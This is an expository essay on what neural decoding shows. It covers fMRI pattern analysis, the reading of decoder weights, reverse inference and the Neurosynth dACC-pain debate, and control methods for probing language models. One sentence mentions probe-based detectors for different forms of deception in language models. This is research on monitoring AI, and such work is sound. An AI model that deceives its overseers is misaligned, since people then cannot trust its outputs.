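In 2007, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher scanned people while they judged the category of shapes, then decoded the category separately for correct and incorrect trials. They could decode it from both retinotopic cortex, the early visual areas that map the visual field, and the lateral occipital complex (LOC), which responds to the shapes of objects. In the LOC, they could do so only when people answered correctly, but decoding accuracy in retinotopic cortex did not depend on the answer in this way. They concluded that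 people's answers draw on only some of the patterns from which a category can be decoded.

The result is better evidence than decoding alone that the brain uses the information in the LOC, but it doesn't show that the information in retinotopic cortex is unused. The LOC receives much of its visual input through those earlier areas. If errors arise at a later stage, the early patterns will look the same on correct and incorrect trials, even though the task depends on them.

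The difference in the LOC also has more than one explanation. Other researchers have found that attending to a set of stripes makes their orientation easier to decode from V1. If people in the shape task paid more attention on some trials, they would have answered more accurately on those trials and their LOC patterns would have been easier to decode, even if the brain relied on shape information from another area.

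Ritchie and colleagues think a link to behaviour is more convincing if it follows from a psychological model. In signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under noise, an observer compares the evidence with a criterion. A natural extension predicts slower answers when the evidence is close to the criterion. If the classifier's boundary corresponds to that criterion, people should respond faster to stimuli whose patterns lie further from it. The distance is

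D(x) = |g(x)| / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²).

With weights of 3 and 4 and b = −10, a pattern of (4, 2) has g = 10 and lies 2 units from the boundary. A pattern of (3, 1) has g = 3 and lies 0.6 units away, so the model predicts a slower answer.

Carlson, Ritchie and their colleagues found the predicted relationship in two studies of object categorisation, one with fMRI and the other with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that neural activity produces. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) then found that distance predicts reaction time in fewer parts of the brain than those where they could decode the category.

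This test is stricter than decoding because it compares patterns within a category as well as between categories. Suppose a classifier places four pictures of animals on the animal side of its boundary in each of two brain regions.

| Picture | Reaction time | Distance in region A | Distance in region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 ms | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 550 ms | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 500 ms | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 450 ms | 4 | 2 |

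Accuracy is 100% in both regions. But the correlation between distance and reaction time is −1 in region A and zero in region B, so only region A has the structure the model predicts.

A similar approach compares the distances between patterns with people's judgements of how similar the stimuli are. Sha and colleagues (2015) found that a single dimension best accounted for the patterns that matched these judgements. This dimension seemed to run gradually from inanimate to animate objects instead of dividing them into two categories.

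Ritchie and colleagues propose such tests as a way to repair the dictum. They argue that information that predicts behaviour in this way is probably in a format the brain can use, but they don't think the existing results establish what a region represents. One reason for caution is that information can be in a usable format without the brain using it. If region A sent a copy of its activity to a region with no output to the rest of the brain, distances in that region would predict reaction times as well as distances in A.

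Differences between pictures can also confound the link between a region's pattern and reaction time, a problem that choice probability avoids. A clear, typical picture of a dog may produce a distinctive pattern in many regions and a fast answer, whether or not any particular region contributes to the answer. Holding the picture constant would remove this confound. But a region that doesn't contribute could still predict reaction time through variation it shares with regions that do, just as a neuron that doesn't contribute to a monkey's choice can still predict it.

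### Why decoder weights do not map the signal

Researchers often want to know which voxels a classifier relies on, and it is tempting to look for the largest weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this can be misleading. Suppose channel 1 records a signal s plus noise d, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the noise:

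x₁ = s + d,
x₂ = d.

The best decoder computes x₁ − x₂ = s. Its weights are 1 and −1, so a map of their sizes would make the two channels look equally important, although channel 2 contains no signal. If s is +1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, a decoder that uses only the sign of channel 1 is right 58% of the time. A decoder that uses only channel 2 is right 50% of the time, and one that subtracts channel 2 from channel 1 is always right.

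A channel with no signal can even receive the larger weight. In another example, channel 1 averages +1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, with a covariance of −0.30. The best weighting then gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Channel 1 alone correlates with the condition at 0.83, channel 2 alone at 0.04, and the weighted sum at 0.92.

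To find the signal, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into an "activation pattern". For a single decoder output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and that output:

aₖ ∝ cov(xₖ, w·x) = (Σw)ₖ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels over all trials. If the two conditions are equally common, the variance of channel 1 over all trials is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27. The entries of the pattern are therefore

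a₁ ∝ 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67,
a₂ ∝ −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.

The pattern correctly assigns the signal to channel 1 only.

The formula has the same form as the one that relates reading weights to choice correlations, (Sw)ₖ, so the correction shows only which channels vary with the decoder's output. A region's activity can vary with a signal without contributing to behaviour. Katz and colleagues found that silencing LIP had no measurable effect on monkeys' judgements of motion, even though its neurons predict those judgements well. Haufe and colleagues suggest that interpretable methods might, in extreme cases, help a surgeon decide where to cut without damaging a function, but an activation pattern alone is not enough for that decision.

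### Successful decoding with the wrong features

Some studies use an encoding model, which predicts voxel activity from features of the stimulus, the reverse of what a classifier does. A researcher might rate words for how strongly they relate to colour, motion, sound, shape and action, and fit a model that predicts each voxel's response from these five ratings. The model can then identify a new word by comparing the pattern it predicts for that word with the observed patterns. If it succeeds, the researcher may conclude that the region encodes words in terms of the five features.

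A simulation shows the flaw in this reasoning. The stimuli are the numbers from 0 to 99,999, and the simulated brain region has 17 voxels that store each number in binary. The encoding model describes each number by its five decimal digits. It uses a linear regression for each voxel, fitted on 90% of the numbers, to predict the binary patterns of the remaining 10,000. For each prediction, the researchers ranked all 10,000 actual patterns by their similarity to it. The correct pattern ranked at the 70th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected by chance. The model can therefore identify numbers better than chance from their decimal digits, even though the region does not store decimal digits.

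It succeeds because the two codes are systematically related. The highest binary digit is 1 for numbers from 65,536 upwards, so its correlation with the first decimal digit is about 0.82. The lowest binary digit is 1 for odd numbers, and its correlation with the last decimal digit is only about 0.17. Similarly, a model that uses sensory features might identify words from activity in a brain region that stores them in a different code. The model's success would rule out only an arbitrary relationship between that code and the sensory features.

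Researchers can also choose the wrong categories. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, imagine an experiment in which all the living things are small and all the non-living things are large. As with shape and colour in the toy network, researchers cannot use the data to tell the two distinctions apart unless they add exceptions, such as elephants and teacups. Gessell and colleagues accept this remedy in practice, but object that some other category might always fit the new stimuli too. That objection applies to most experiments, and it becomes less worrying as researchers rule out the plausible alternatives. A more practical concern is that researchers may not think of those alternatives. After Haxby and colleagues decoded categories such as bottles and chairs from the ventral temporal cortex, other researchers found that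 activity there also depends on an object's real-world size and on whether it is animate.

### When decoding fails

A classifier can also fail to decode information that neurons carry. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, compared fMRI with recordings from single neurons in the face patches, small areas of a monkey's temporal cortex that respond to faces. The monkeys saw five men's faces, each from five viewpoints. With fMRI, the researchers could decode the viewpoint from every patch, but not whose face it was. Yet neurons in the anterior patches carried strong information about identity, and those in one patch, AL, encoded both identity and viewpoint.

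Dubois had tested several explanations in an earlier version of the study, with two scanned monkeys and four faces. In the most anterior patch, AM, the responses of 159 neurons were enough to identify the faces almost perfectly, but fMRI gave no significant information about identity. Weaker fMRI signals in AM did not explain this, because one monkey's AM signal was about as good as the signal in the other monkey's patches where viewpoint could be decoded. The number of active neurons did not explain it either. In AL, viewpoint activated a slightly smaller share of neurons than identity did, yet of the two, fMRI could detect only viewpoint.

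The remaining explanation was clustering. Neurons that prefer the same viewpoint tend to sit close together, while those that prefer the same face are more scattered. If a voxel contains 100,000 neurons and each prefers one of two faces at random, the two groups will typically differ by only about 316 neurons, or 0.3% of the total, so the voxel will respond almost equally to both faces. The neurons that receive this activity avoid the problem because they can weight neighboring cells differently.

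The comparison is weaker because most of the neurons came from animals that were not scanned. Neuroskeptic (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, notes that in the published study four monkeys had electrodes and five were scanned, but only one had both. However, the face patches are very similar from monkey to monkey, so the scanned animals are unlikely to have lacked neurons that encode identity. In the earlier version of the study, one of the four faces was easy to classify in some patches, but Dubois attributed this to that man's photographs being noticeably brighter.

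Better statistics cannot turn a failure to decode into evidence that the neurons carry no information. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (2026) uses Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor above 3 counts as evidence that decoding accuracy is above chance, a factor below 1/3 counts as evidence that it is at chance, and anything in between is inconclusive. This distinguishes chance-level accuracy from a lack of data, but chance-level accuracy only shows that a particular classifier could not extract the information from voxels.

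### Causal conclusions from encoding and decoding

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, work out which causal conclusions encoding and decoding models can support. They call a feature of brain activity, such as a voxel's response, relevant for encoding if it is statistically related to the experimental condition. It is relevant for decoding if adding it to all the other measured features improves the best possible prediction of the condition. The condition can be a stimulus, which comes before the brain activity, or a response, which comes after it.

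| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the stimulus, direct or indirect | Possible cause of the response |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but helps to interpret other features | Not a cause, but helps to interpret other features |
| No | No | Not an effect, and no help with other features | Not a cause, and no help with other features |

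Only an encoding model of a stimulus can clearly establish a causal relationship by itself. If the experimenter chooses the stimulus at random, nothing else can have influenced both the stimulus and the brain, so any brain feature related to the stimulus must be an effect of it.

A feature's relevance for decoding does not by itself show whether the stimulus affects that feature. Suppose the stimulus changes feature 1, which in turn changes feature 2. Feature 2 is an effect of the stimulus, but it is irrelevant for decoding because it adds no information about the stimulus once feature 1 is known. The noise channel in the example by Haufe and colleagues is not affected by the stimulus, but it is relevant for decoding because the decoder can use it to remove noise from the other channel. Weichwald and colleagues say that such a feature provides "brain state context".

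When researchers relate brain activity to a response, no entry in the table establishes that a feature causes the response. Suppose feature 1 influences both the response and feature 2. Feature 2 will then predict the response without affecting it, like an unread neuron. If the researchers have measured feature 1, they may notice that feature 2 adds nothing to the prediction and conclude that it is not a direct cause. If they haven't, feature 2 will be relevant for both encoding and decoding, as a cause would be. The comparison of correct and incorrect trials and the reaction-time test both have this problem, since they relate brain activity to something the person does afterwards.

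Weichwald and colleagues apply the rules to a published claim that the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, improves memory by influencing the hippocampus. If the claim is right, amygdala activity should predict memory but add nothing to the prediction once hippocampal activity is known. The same pattern would appear if the hippocampus influenced both the amygdala and memory, so finding it would show only that the amygdala does not affect memory directly.

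Weichwald and colleagues also applied the rules to electrical recordings from the scalps of 18 men, who saw an instruction either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Some rhythms in higher cortical areas, including the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, were related to the instruction but did not improve the decoder. The researchers concluded that the instruction affected these areas only through other brain activity, but directly affected 8–14 Hz rhythms over sensorimotor areas, visual areas, or both. "Directly" means only that no other measured feature lies between the instruction and the rhythm.

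The negative conclusions also depend on assuming that no two influences cancel each other out and that the researchers have enough data to detect every relationship. If a choice depends on thousands of independent neurons, for example, each neuron's relation to the choice may be too weak to detect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that a given neuron was not a cause.

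## Can a mental process be inferred from an active brain region?

A decoding study usually tests its classifier on the same task that supplied the training data. Researchers often want to go further and use what they know from earlier experiments to identify a mental process in a new one. They find that a region is active during a new task, recall that it was also active in studies of reward, and conclude that people find the new task rewarding. This is called reverse inference, a term that the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack made popular. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, sets out the reasoning in three steps:

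1. Area Z was active during task A in this study.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were thought to be using process X.
3. Therefore, task A engages process X.

In one of Poldrack's examples, people played an economic game in which they could punish partners who had let them down. Effective punishment activated the dorsal striatum, which is also active in many studies of reward, and the researchers inferred that punishing is rewarding. Another team compared striatal activity in rats suckling pups and rats given cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Popular accounts of brain imaging go further. In *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack quotes a claim, based on increased activity in the insula, that voters who disliked the US politician John Edwards felt disgust when they saw his picture.

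In forward inference, researchers choose tasks that engage a process and observe which regions respond. Even if many such studies show that reward activates the striatum, step 3 doesn't follow, because other processes may activate the striatum too. The conclusion would be certain only if area Z were never active without process X.

### Calculating the probability

Reverse inference can still provide evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Let P(X) be the probability that the task engages process X before anyone looks at the brain (the prior). The probability after observing activity in area Z (the posterior) is

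P(X | Z) = P(Z | X)P(X) / [P(Z | X)P(X) + P(Z | not X)P(not X)].

Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that engage a process and 40% of tasks that do not. If the prior probability that a task engages the process is 50%, the posterior probability, given that the region is active, is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or 67%. If the prior is 10%, then out of 1,000 tasks, the region is active in 80 of the 100 that engage the process and 360 of the 900 that do not. The posterior is then 80/440, or 18%.

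The calculation is simpler with odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Observing the activity multiplies the odds of X by the Bayes factor, P(Z | X)/P(Z | not X), which is 2 in this example. The table compares this region with two others.

| Active when the process is engaged | Active when it is not | Bayes factor | Posterior from a 50% prior | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
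| 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 2% | 10 | 91% | 53% |

The third region usually stays inactive when the process is engaged, yet its activity is by far the best evidence for the process because the region is selective. The formula does not include the strength of the activation, so a strong response is better evidence than a weak one only if strong responses are more selective.

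Poldrack notes that the prior tends to be low where researchers rely on reverse inference most, because they are usually looking for a process that their task does not directly manipulate. Behavioural evidence can raise it. Greene and colleagues scanned people who were considering moral dilemmas, and took activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and two other regions as a sign of emotion. In personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, people also took longer to answer "appropriate" than "inappropriate". In impersonal dilemmas the pattern was reversed. Poldrack thinks the response times make the inference more convincing, to the extent that they reflect emotional conflict. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique, argues that the imaging evidence remains weak because the regions take part in many different processes. If so, most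 of the support for the inference comes from the response times.

### Broca's area and language

Poldrack estimated a Bayes factor using data from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He tested how strongly activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, supports the inference that language processing is taking place. He defined the region as a cube 20 millimetres wide.

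| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.3, below the usual threshold of 3 for moderate evidence. If the prior probability of language is 50%, activity in the region raises it to 69%. If the prior is instead the share of language comparisons in the database, 27%, the posterior is 45%, so language remains slightly less likely than not, even though this is one of the best-known links between a region and a function.

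Smaller regions were more selective. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Researchers often equate Broca's area with a structure about the size of a cube 28 millimetres wide, so many published inferences probably rest on weak evidence.

The estimate also depends on how the database classifies experiments and which experiments it includes. BrainMap's categories, such as "language" and "attention", are much coarser than the processes in psychological theories. P(Z | not X) is an average over whatever else researchers happened to study. If they had run more experiments on other tasks that activate Broca's area, the Bayes factor for language would have been lower without any difference in the brain.

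### Narrower comparisons

One remedy is to calculate the probabilities for a single task. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, argues that a region can be selective within a task even if it responds to many others. Suppose the region is active in 80% of tasks with the process and 40% of tasks without it, but within one type of task the second figure falls to 10% while the first stays the same. The Bayes factor is then 8 instead of 2, and a prior of 10% rises to 47% instead of 18%.

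Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepts the analysis but doubts that it helps much in practice. Researchers rarely have earlier data from a very similar task. They mostly use reverse inference where they do not know what to expect.

The philosopher Edouard Machery suggested in 2014 that researchers should compare two specific hypotheses without using priors. *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Calzavarini and Cevolani, 2022) describes this as one of several attempts to rescue the method. Suppose one theory holds that a task engages fear and another that it engages working memory. If a region is active in 60% of fear tasks and 20% of working-memory tasks, its activity favours the first theory by 3 to 1. This ratio does not depend on how many other processes activate the region or how common fear is.

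This suits experiments that test two rival theories, but it only compares those two, and both may be wrong. A region that is active in 60% of fear tasks may be just as active when people are surprised. A researcher also still needs a prior to know which theory is more probable. If the working-memory theory was nine times as plausible as its rival beforehand, it remains three times as plausible afterwards. Henson (2006) also proposes using imaging to choose between theories, but by looking for qualitatively different patterns of activity across the brain.

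Whole-brain patterns might also make reverse inference more selective. If ten regions each doubled the odds of a process and provided independent evidence, together they would multiply the odds by 1,024. Activity in different regions is usually correlated, so the real gain is smaller. A classifier can learn how much each region adds, but one trained only on pain and no pain has not been trained to distinguish pain from working memory. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) warns that conclusions from a single study may reflect only that study's task, and proposes decoding across many studies. This widens the range of alternatives, but only to processes that researchers have studied and labelled.

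Calzavarini and Cevolani argue that the debate has neglected a more modest use of reverse inference, which is to suggest hypotheses to test in later experiments. A posterior of 18% can justify running an experiment even though it gives little reason to believe the conclusion. *Inference to the best neuroscientific explanation* (Coraci, Douven and Cevolani, 2024) also analyses reverse inference as a search for the best explanation of the activity. The best explanation on a researcher's list may still be improbable, because the list may omit the right one.

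### Neurosynth

Poldrack had to search BrainMap by hand. In 2011, Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and three colleagues introduced Neurosynth, which automates the work. Its software extracts the brain coordinates that each paper reports as active and the terms it uses often. For any location and term, such as "pain", the software compares how often the location is active in papers that use the term and in papers that don't. It then applies Bayes' rule with a prior of 50% for every term.

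Neurosynth covered 10,903 studies by June 2015, far more than anyone could classify by hand, but a word in a paper is only a rough guide to the participants' mental processes. The software also treats increases and decreases in activity alike if both appear in a paper's tables. And if researchers expect a region to respond to pain, they may be more likely to report activity there when they find it.

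Psychiatric researchers are starting to apply similar methods to structural brain scans. Liloia (2024) discusses using Bayesian reverse inference to find brain changes that are selective for one disorder. A change shared by most patients with one disorder is of little use for diagnosis if it is equally common in others. Estimating selectivity requires data on many disorders, so Liloia calls on researchers to share their scans systematically.

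### Is the dorsal anterior cingulate selective for pain?

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is active in studies of pain, executive control, conflict between responses, and salience (how much something stands out). In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) used Neurosynth to decide which of these the area is selective for. Their forward maps showed that all four kinds of process activate the area. Only the reverse maps for pain terms covered most of it.

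They then examined eight locations along the dACC. The term "pain" was significantly associated with activity at seven of them, "conflict" at one, and "executive" and "salience" at none. They compared the terms using z-scores, which measure how incompatible the data are with no association. The z-score for pain reached 11.98, and it was the highest of several hundred psychological terms at six of the eight locations. They concluded that pain is the only one of these processes that researchers can reliably infer from dACC activity.

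Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, objected that a z-score measures the strength of the evidence for an association, not the strength of the association. Suppose a location is active in 20% of the 10,500 or so studies that do not use a given term. If it is active in 30% of 400 studies that use term A, the z-score is about 4.9. If it is active in 35% of 100 studies that use term B, the z-score is about 3.7, although the association with B is stronger. With a 50% prior for each term, Neurosynth's posterior probabilities at one dACC location were 86% for "experiencing", 82% for "pain" and 81% for "empathic". At another, "aversive" and "anxiety disorders" had higher posteriors than "pain".

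The 50% prior is also much higher than the base rate in the database. Yarkoni (2015) reports in *Still not selective* that only about 3.5% of the studies use the word "pain". With a prior of 3.5%, the posterior is no higher than 10% in most of the dACC, so activity there roughly triples the odds of pain at most. The table shows how tripling the odds changes the probability of pain for different priors.

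| Prior probability of pain | Posterior |
|---|---|
| 1%, for example in a purely visual task | 3% |
| 3.5%, the share of studies that use the word | 10% |
| 50%, Neurosynth's default | 75% |
| 90%, when the researcher already expects pain | 96% |

The word "motor" appears in about 18% of studies. If activity gave no information about movement, the posterior probability of "motor" would therefore stay at about 18%, well above that of "pain". In Yarkoni's maps, the posterior for "motor" is higher than for "pain" throughout the dACC, although most of the z-scores are higher for "pain".

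Lieberman and Eisenberger knew that the 50% prior was artificial. They warned that a posterior of 82% does not mean an 82% chance that a study was about pain, but they defended the prior because it stops common terms from swamping rare ones. That is a good reason to use it for comparing associations, but inferring what people in a new study are experiencing requires a realistic prior. The frequencies in the database are not necessarily realistic either, since they reflect what researchers choose to publish. Yarkoni points out that pain could be ten times as common in life as in fMRI studies. The best prior comes from the new task itself, so no database can supply it automatically.

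In a reply that Yarkoni quotes, Lieberman and Eisenberger said they had meant that pain activates the dACC more reliably than executive control, conflict or salience does, not that only pain activates it. Yarkoni had tested claims of this kind by taking pairs of terms and comparing studies that used only one term with studies that used only the other. Pain activated the dACC more often than emotion or touch did, but the results did not separate pain from salience, fear or the control of bodily functions such as heart rate. These comparisons had little statistical power, so they don't show that the processes activate the area equally, but they leave even the weaker claim without good support. Researchers can also produce intense pain in a scanner easily, whereas the pictures they use to evoke emotions are usually mild. The dACC could therefore respond more often in pain studies even if it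 played the same role in pain and emotion.

In *Pain in the ACC?* (2016), Wager, Atlas and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity near one of the eight locations, rather than relying on word counts. They found that 12% of the studies were about pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018) gives their figures for other topics: 19% for attention, 12% each for emotion and memory, and 8% for language. Anyone who inferred pain from activity at this location would usually be wrong.

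However, 12% is more than three times the share of studies in the whole database that use the word "pain". The comparison is rough, because one figure counts topics and the other counts words, but it suggests that activity at this location raises the probability of pain. Yarkoni agrees that parts of the dACC respond preferentially in pain studies. The disagreement is over whether that justifies calling the area "selective" for pain, and the low posterior shows that it does not.

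Even perfect selectivity would not show that the brain uses the dACC to produce pain, since the dACC might only receive a signal from the areas that produce it. Lieberman and Eisenberger cite lesion studies in humans and animals as evidence that the dACC contributes to the distress of pain, though not to the sense of its location or intensity. Those studies give more direct evidence than Neurosynth about whether the brain uses the dACC to produce pain, but they are compatible with the dACC contributing to many other processes.

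## Does a probe report a model's computation or only its input?

Probes on language models have much cleaner data than classifiers on fMRI recordings, and they often score close to 100%. But a high score may tell us little about how the model works, so researchers have developed several controls to find out what explains the score.

### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a company wants to detect prompts that ask for something harmful. It labels each prompt in a collection as harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0), runs the prompts through the model and saves the activation h at one layer. It usually takes the activation at the last token, because by then attention has brought in information from the whole prompt. The most common linear probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

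p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(w·h + b)]).

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only w and b, to minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ(w₁² + … + w_d²).

The first part penalises wrong predictions, especially confident ones, and the second penalises large weights.

Researchers need to test the probe on new prompts, because a linear probe can usually fit even random labels when each activation has 5,120 numbers and there are 600 training prompts. They report the probe's accuracy or its AUROC, which they calculate like choice probability, with harmful and harmless prompts in place of the two choices.

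A probe may score highly at detecting harmful prompts because the model has computed that they are harmful and uses that information, but there are other possible explanations. The probe may have learned to classify the prompts itself, from activations that encode little more than the words. Harmfulness may correlate with something else in the input, such as the format of the prompts, which the probe detects instead. Or the model may compute harmfulness without using it.

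| Control | What the researcher compares with the probe | Explanation it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The same probe trained on random labels | The probe memorised a label for each word |
| Untrained network | The same probe on a network with random weights | The words and the network's architecture are enough, without training |
| Input-only baseline | A classifier that reads the text but no activations | Cues that this classifier can read are enough |
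| Matched data | The probe's score when wording and format no longer predict the property | The probe reads wording or format |

None of these controls shows that the model needs the property. For that, researchers have to change the model's task or its activations.

### Random labels and untrained networks

Researchers introduced control tasks when most probes tested for grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. A probe could succeed because ELMo represents parts of speech, or because the probe identifies the word from its activation and has learned that "dog", for example, is usually a noun.

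In the control task, each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because the researchers invented them, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The memorised tags still help the probe on new test sentences, since most of the same words appear there. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

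| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, which may make it easier for the probe to identify the word and assign its usual tag.

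Hewitt and Liang also tested a network with random weights that received ELMo's trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for individual words. A linear probe on this network reached 96.3%, so training seems to have added almost nothing to the second layer. But the probe's selectivity was only 20.6, which suggests that it relied more on recognising words. Training helped more clearly on the harder task of finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, where accuracy was 79.9% in the untrained network, 89.7% in ELMo's first layer and 84.5% in its second.

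Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they reward pure memorisation and do not resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in a control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone, since activations that clearly identify each word also make the tags easier to learn.

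High selectivity does not rule out a confound either. Barez and colleagues treat it as a sign that activations encode the property, but a probe for harm may detect the format of the prompts instead. If format correlates with the real labels but not with random ones, the probe will predict the real labels well and the random ones poorly. Its selectivity will be high even though it does not detect harm.

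To test whether a probe relies only on a suspected confound, the control should preserve that confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could predict success well from position alone. One control shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position, which preserved the relationship between position and success but removed any other relationship with success. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they must have used information besides position.

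Memorisation may become a bigger concern again as probes become more complex, because a more flexible probe can learn more of the task by itself. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes detectors that learn which tokens to attend to, and introduces one that attends across both layers and positions. The argument for these detectors is that models may represent different forms of deception differently, so a single direction could miss some.

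### Properties that a model does not need

A model may encode a property that does not help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then froze the networks and trained probes to predict the tense of other sentences. They repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

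| Property | Probe accuracy after ordinary training | Probe accuracy when the property never varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

These figures are for networks that average their activations over the words of a sentence, and chance is 50%. Both groups had the same amount of training data. The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could have helped.

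Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. With randomly initialized embeddings, tense accuracy was lower but still nearly the same in both groups (63.8% and 63.1%). Probing a network therefore partly measures what its embeddings already contained.

In the most extreme test, networks read two strings of the letters a and b and decided whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less information about the c but did the task just as well. The likely reason is that reading the c changes a network's internal state, and removing that change would not improve the performance of a network with spare capacity.

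These networks were much simpler than current language models, which learn to predict all kinds of text and probably have some use for tense. The more relevant issue for them is whether a property matters for a particular behaviour. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, examined this for grammar in 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. One of their probes learns a matrix B for which

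‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

approximates the number of steps between words i and j in the sentence's grammatical tree. The researchers connect the words that are closest by this measure and count how many links are correct. They compared the probe scores with the models' performance on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A typical pair contrasts "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" with the same sentence ending in "donates". A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

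None of the three types of syntax probe significantly predicted which models did better on BLiMP (p = 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998). Across 13 types of grammatical phenomenon, the only significant relationships were between two of the probes and performance on agreement between words such as "himself" and their antecedents. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that even this result reflects syntax, because a control probe trained to recover context-independent similarities between words predicted the models' performance on irregular word forms.

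The comparison across models is not very sensitive. With 32 models, only a correlation of about 0.35 or more would have been significant, and the p-value of 0.117 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. The models' overall BLiMP scores were also fairly similar, which left little variation to predict.

Comparisons within models avoid this problem. For four difficult sets, the researchers checked whether the probe found the link that matters, such as the one between "guests" and "donate". In three of these sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40–60% of sentences. If each were right 60% of the time independently, they would agree on 52%. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly better trees for the pairs they got right. The trees these probes recover therefore seem to have little to do with most of the models' judgements.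 The models may still use grammatical structure in a form the probes do not capture.

### Predicting activations from properties

Scores for different properties are hard to compare. In wav2vec2, a speech model, a probe can identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. This does not mean that speaker identity plays a larger part in the activations, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, use an "encoding probe", which predicts activations from properties, like the encoding models in fMRI research. They describe the input with several sets of features, including acoustics, speech sounds, speaker, grammar and words, and fit a linear regression from all of them to the activation. The unexplained variance is

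UV = (sum of squared prediction errors) / (total sum of squares).

They then leave out one set and refit the regression. The contribution of set j is

UV(all sets except j) − UV(all sets).

Because the other sets remain, this measures only what j adds to them. If grammar helped predict activations only because certain words are usually nouns, leaving it out would make no difference as long as the words were still included.

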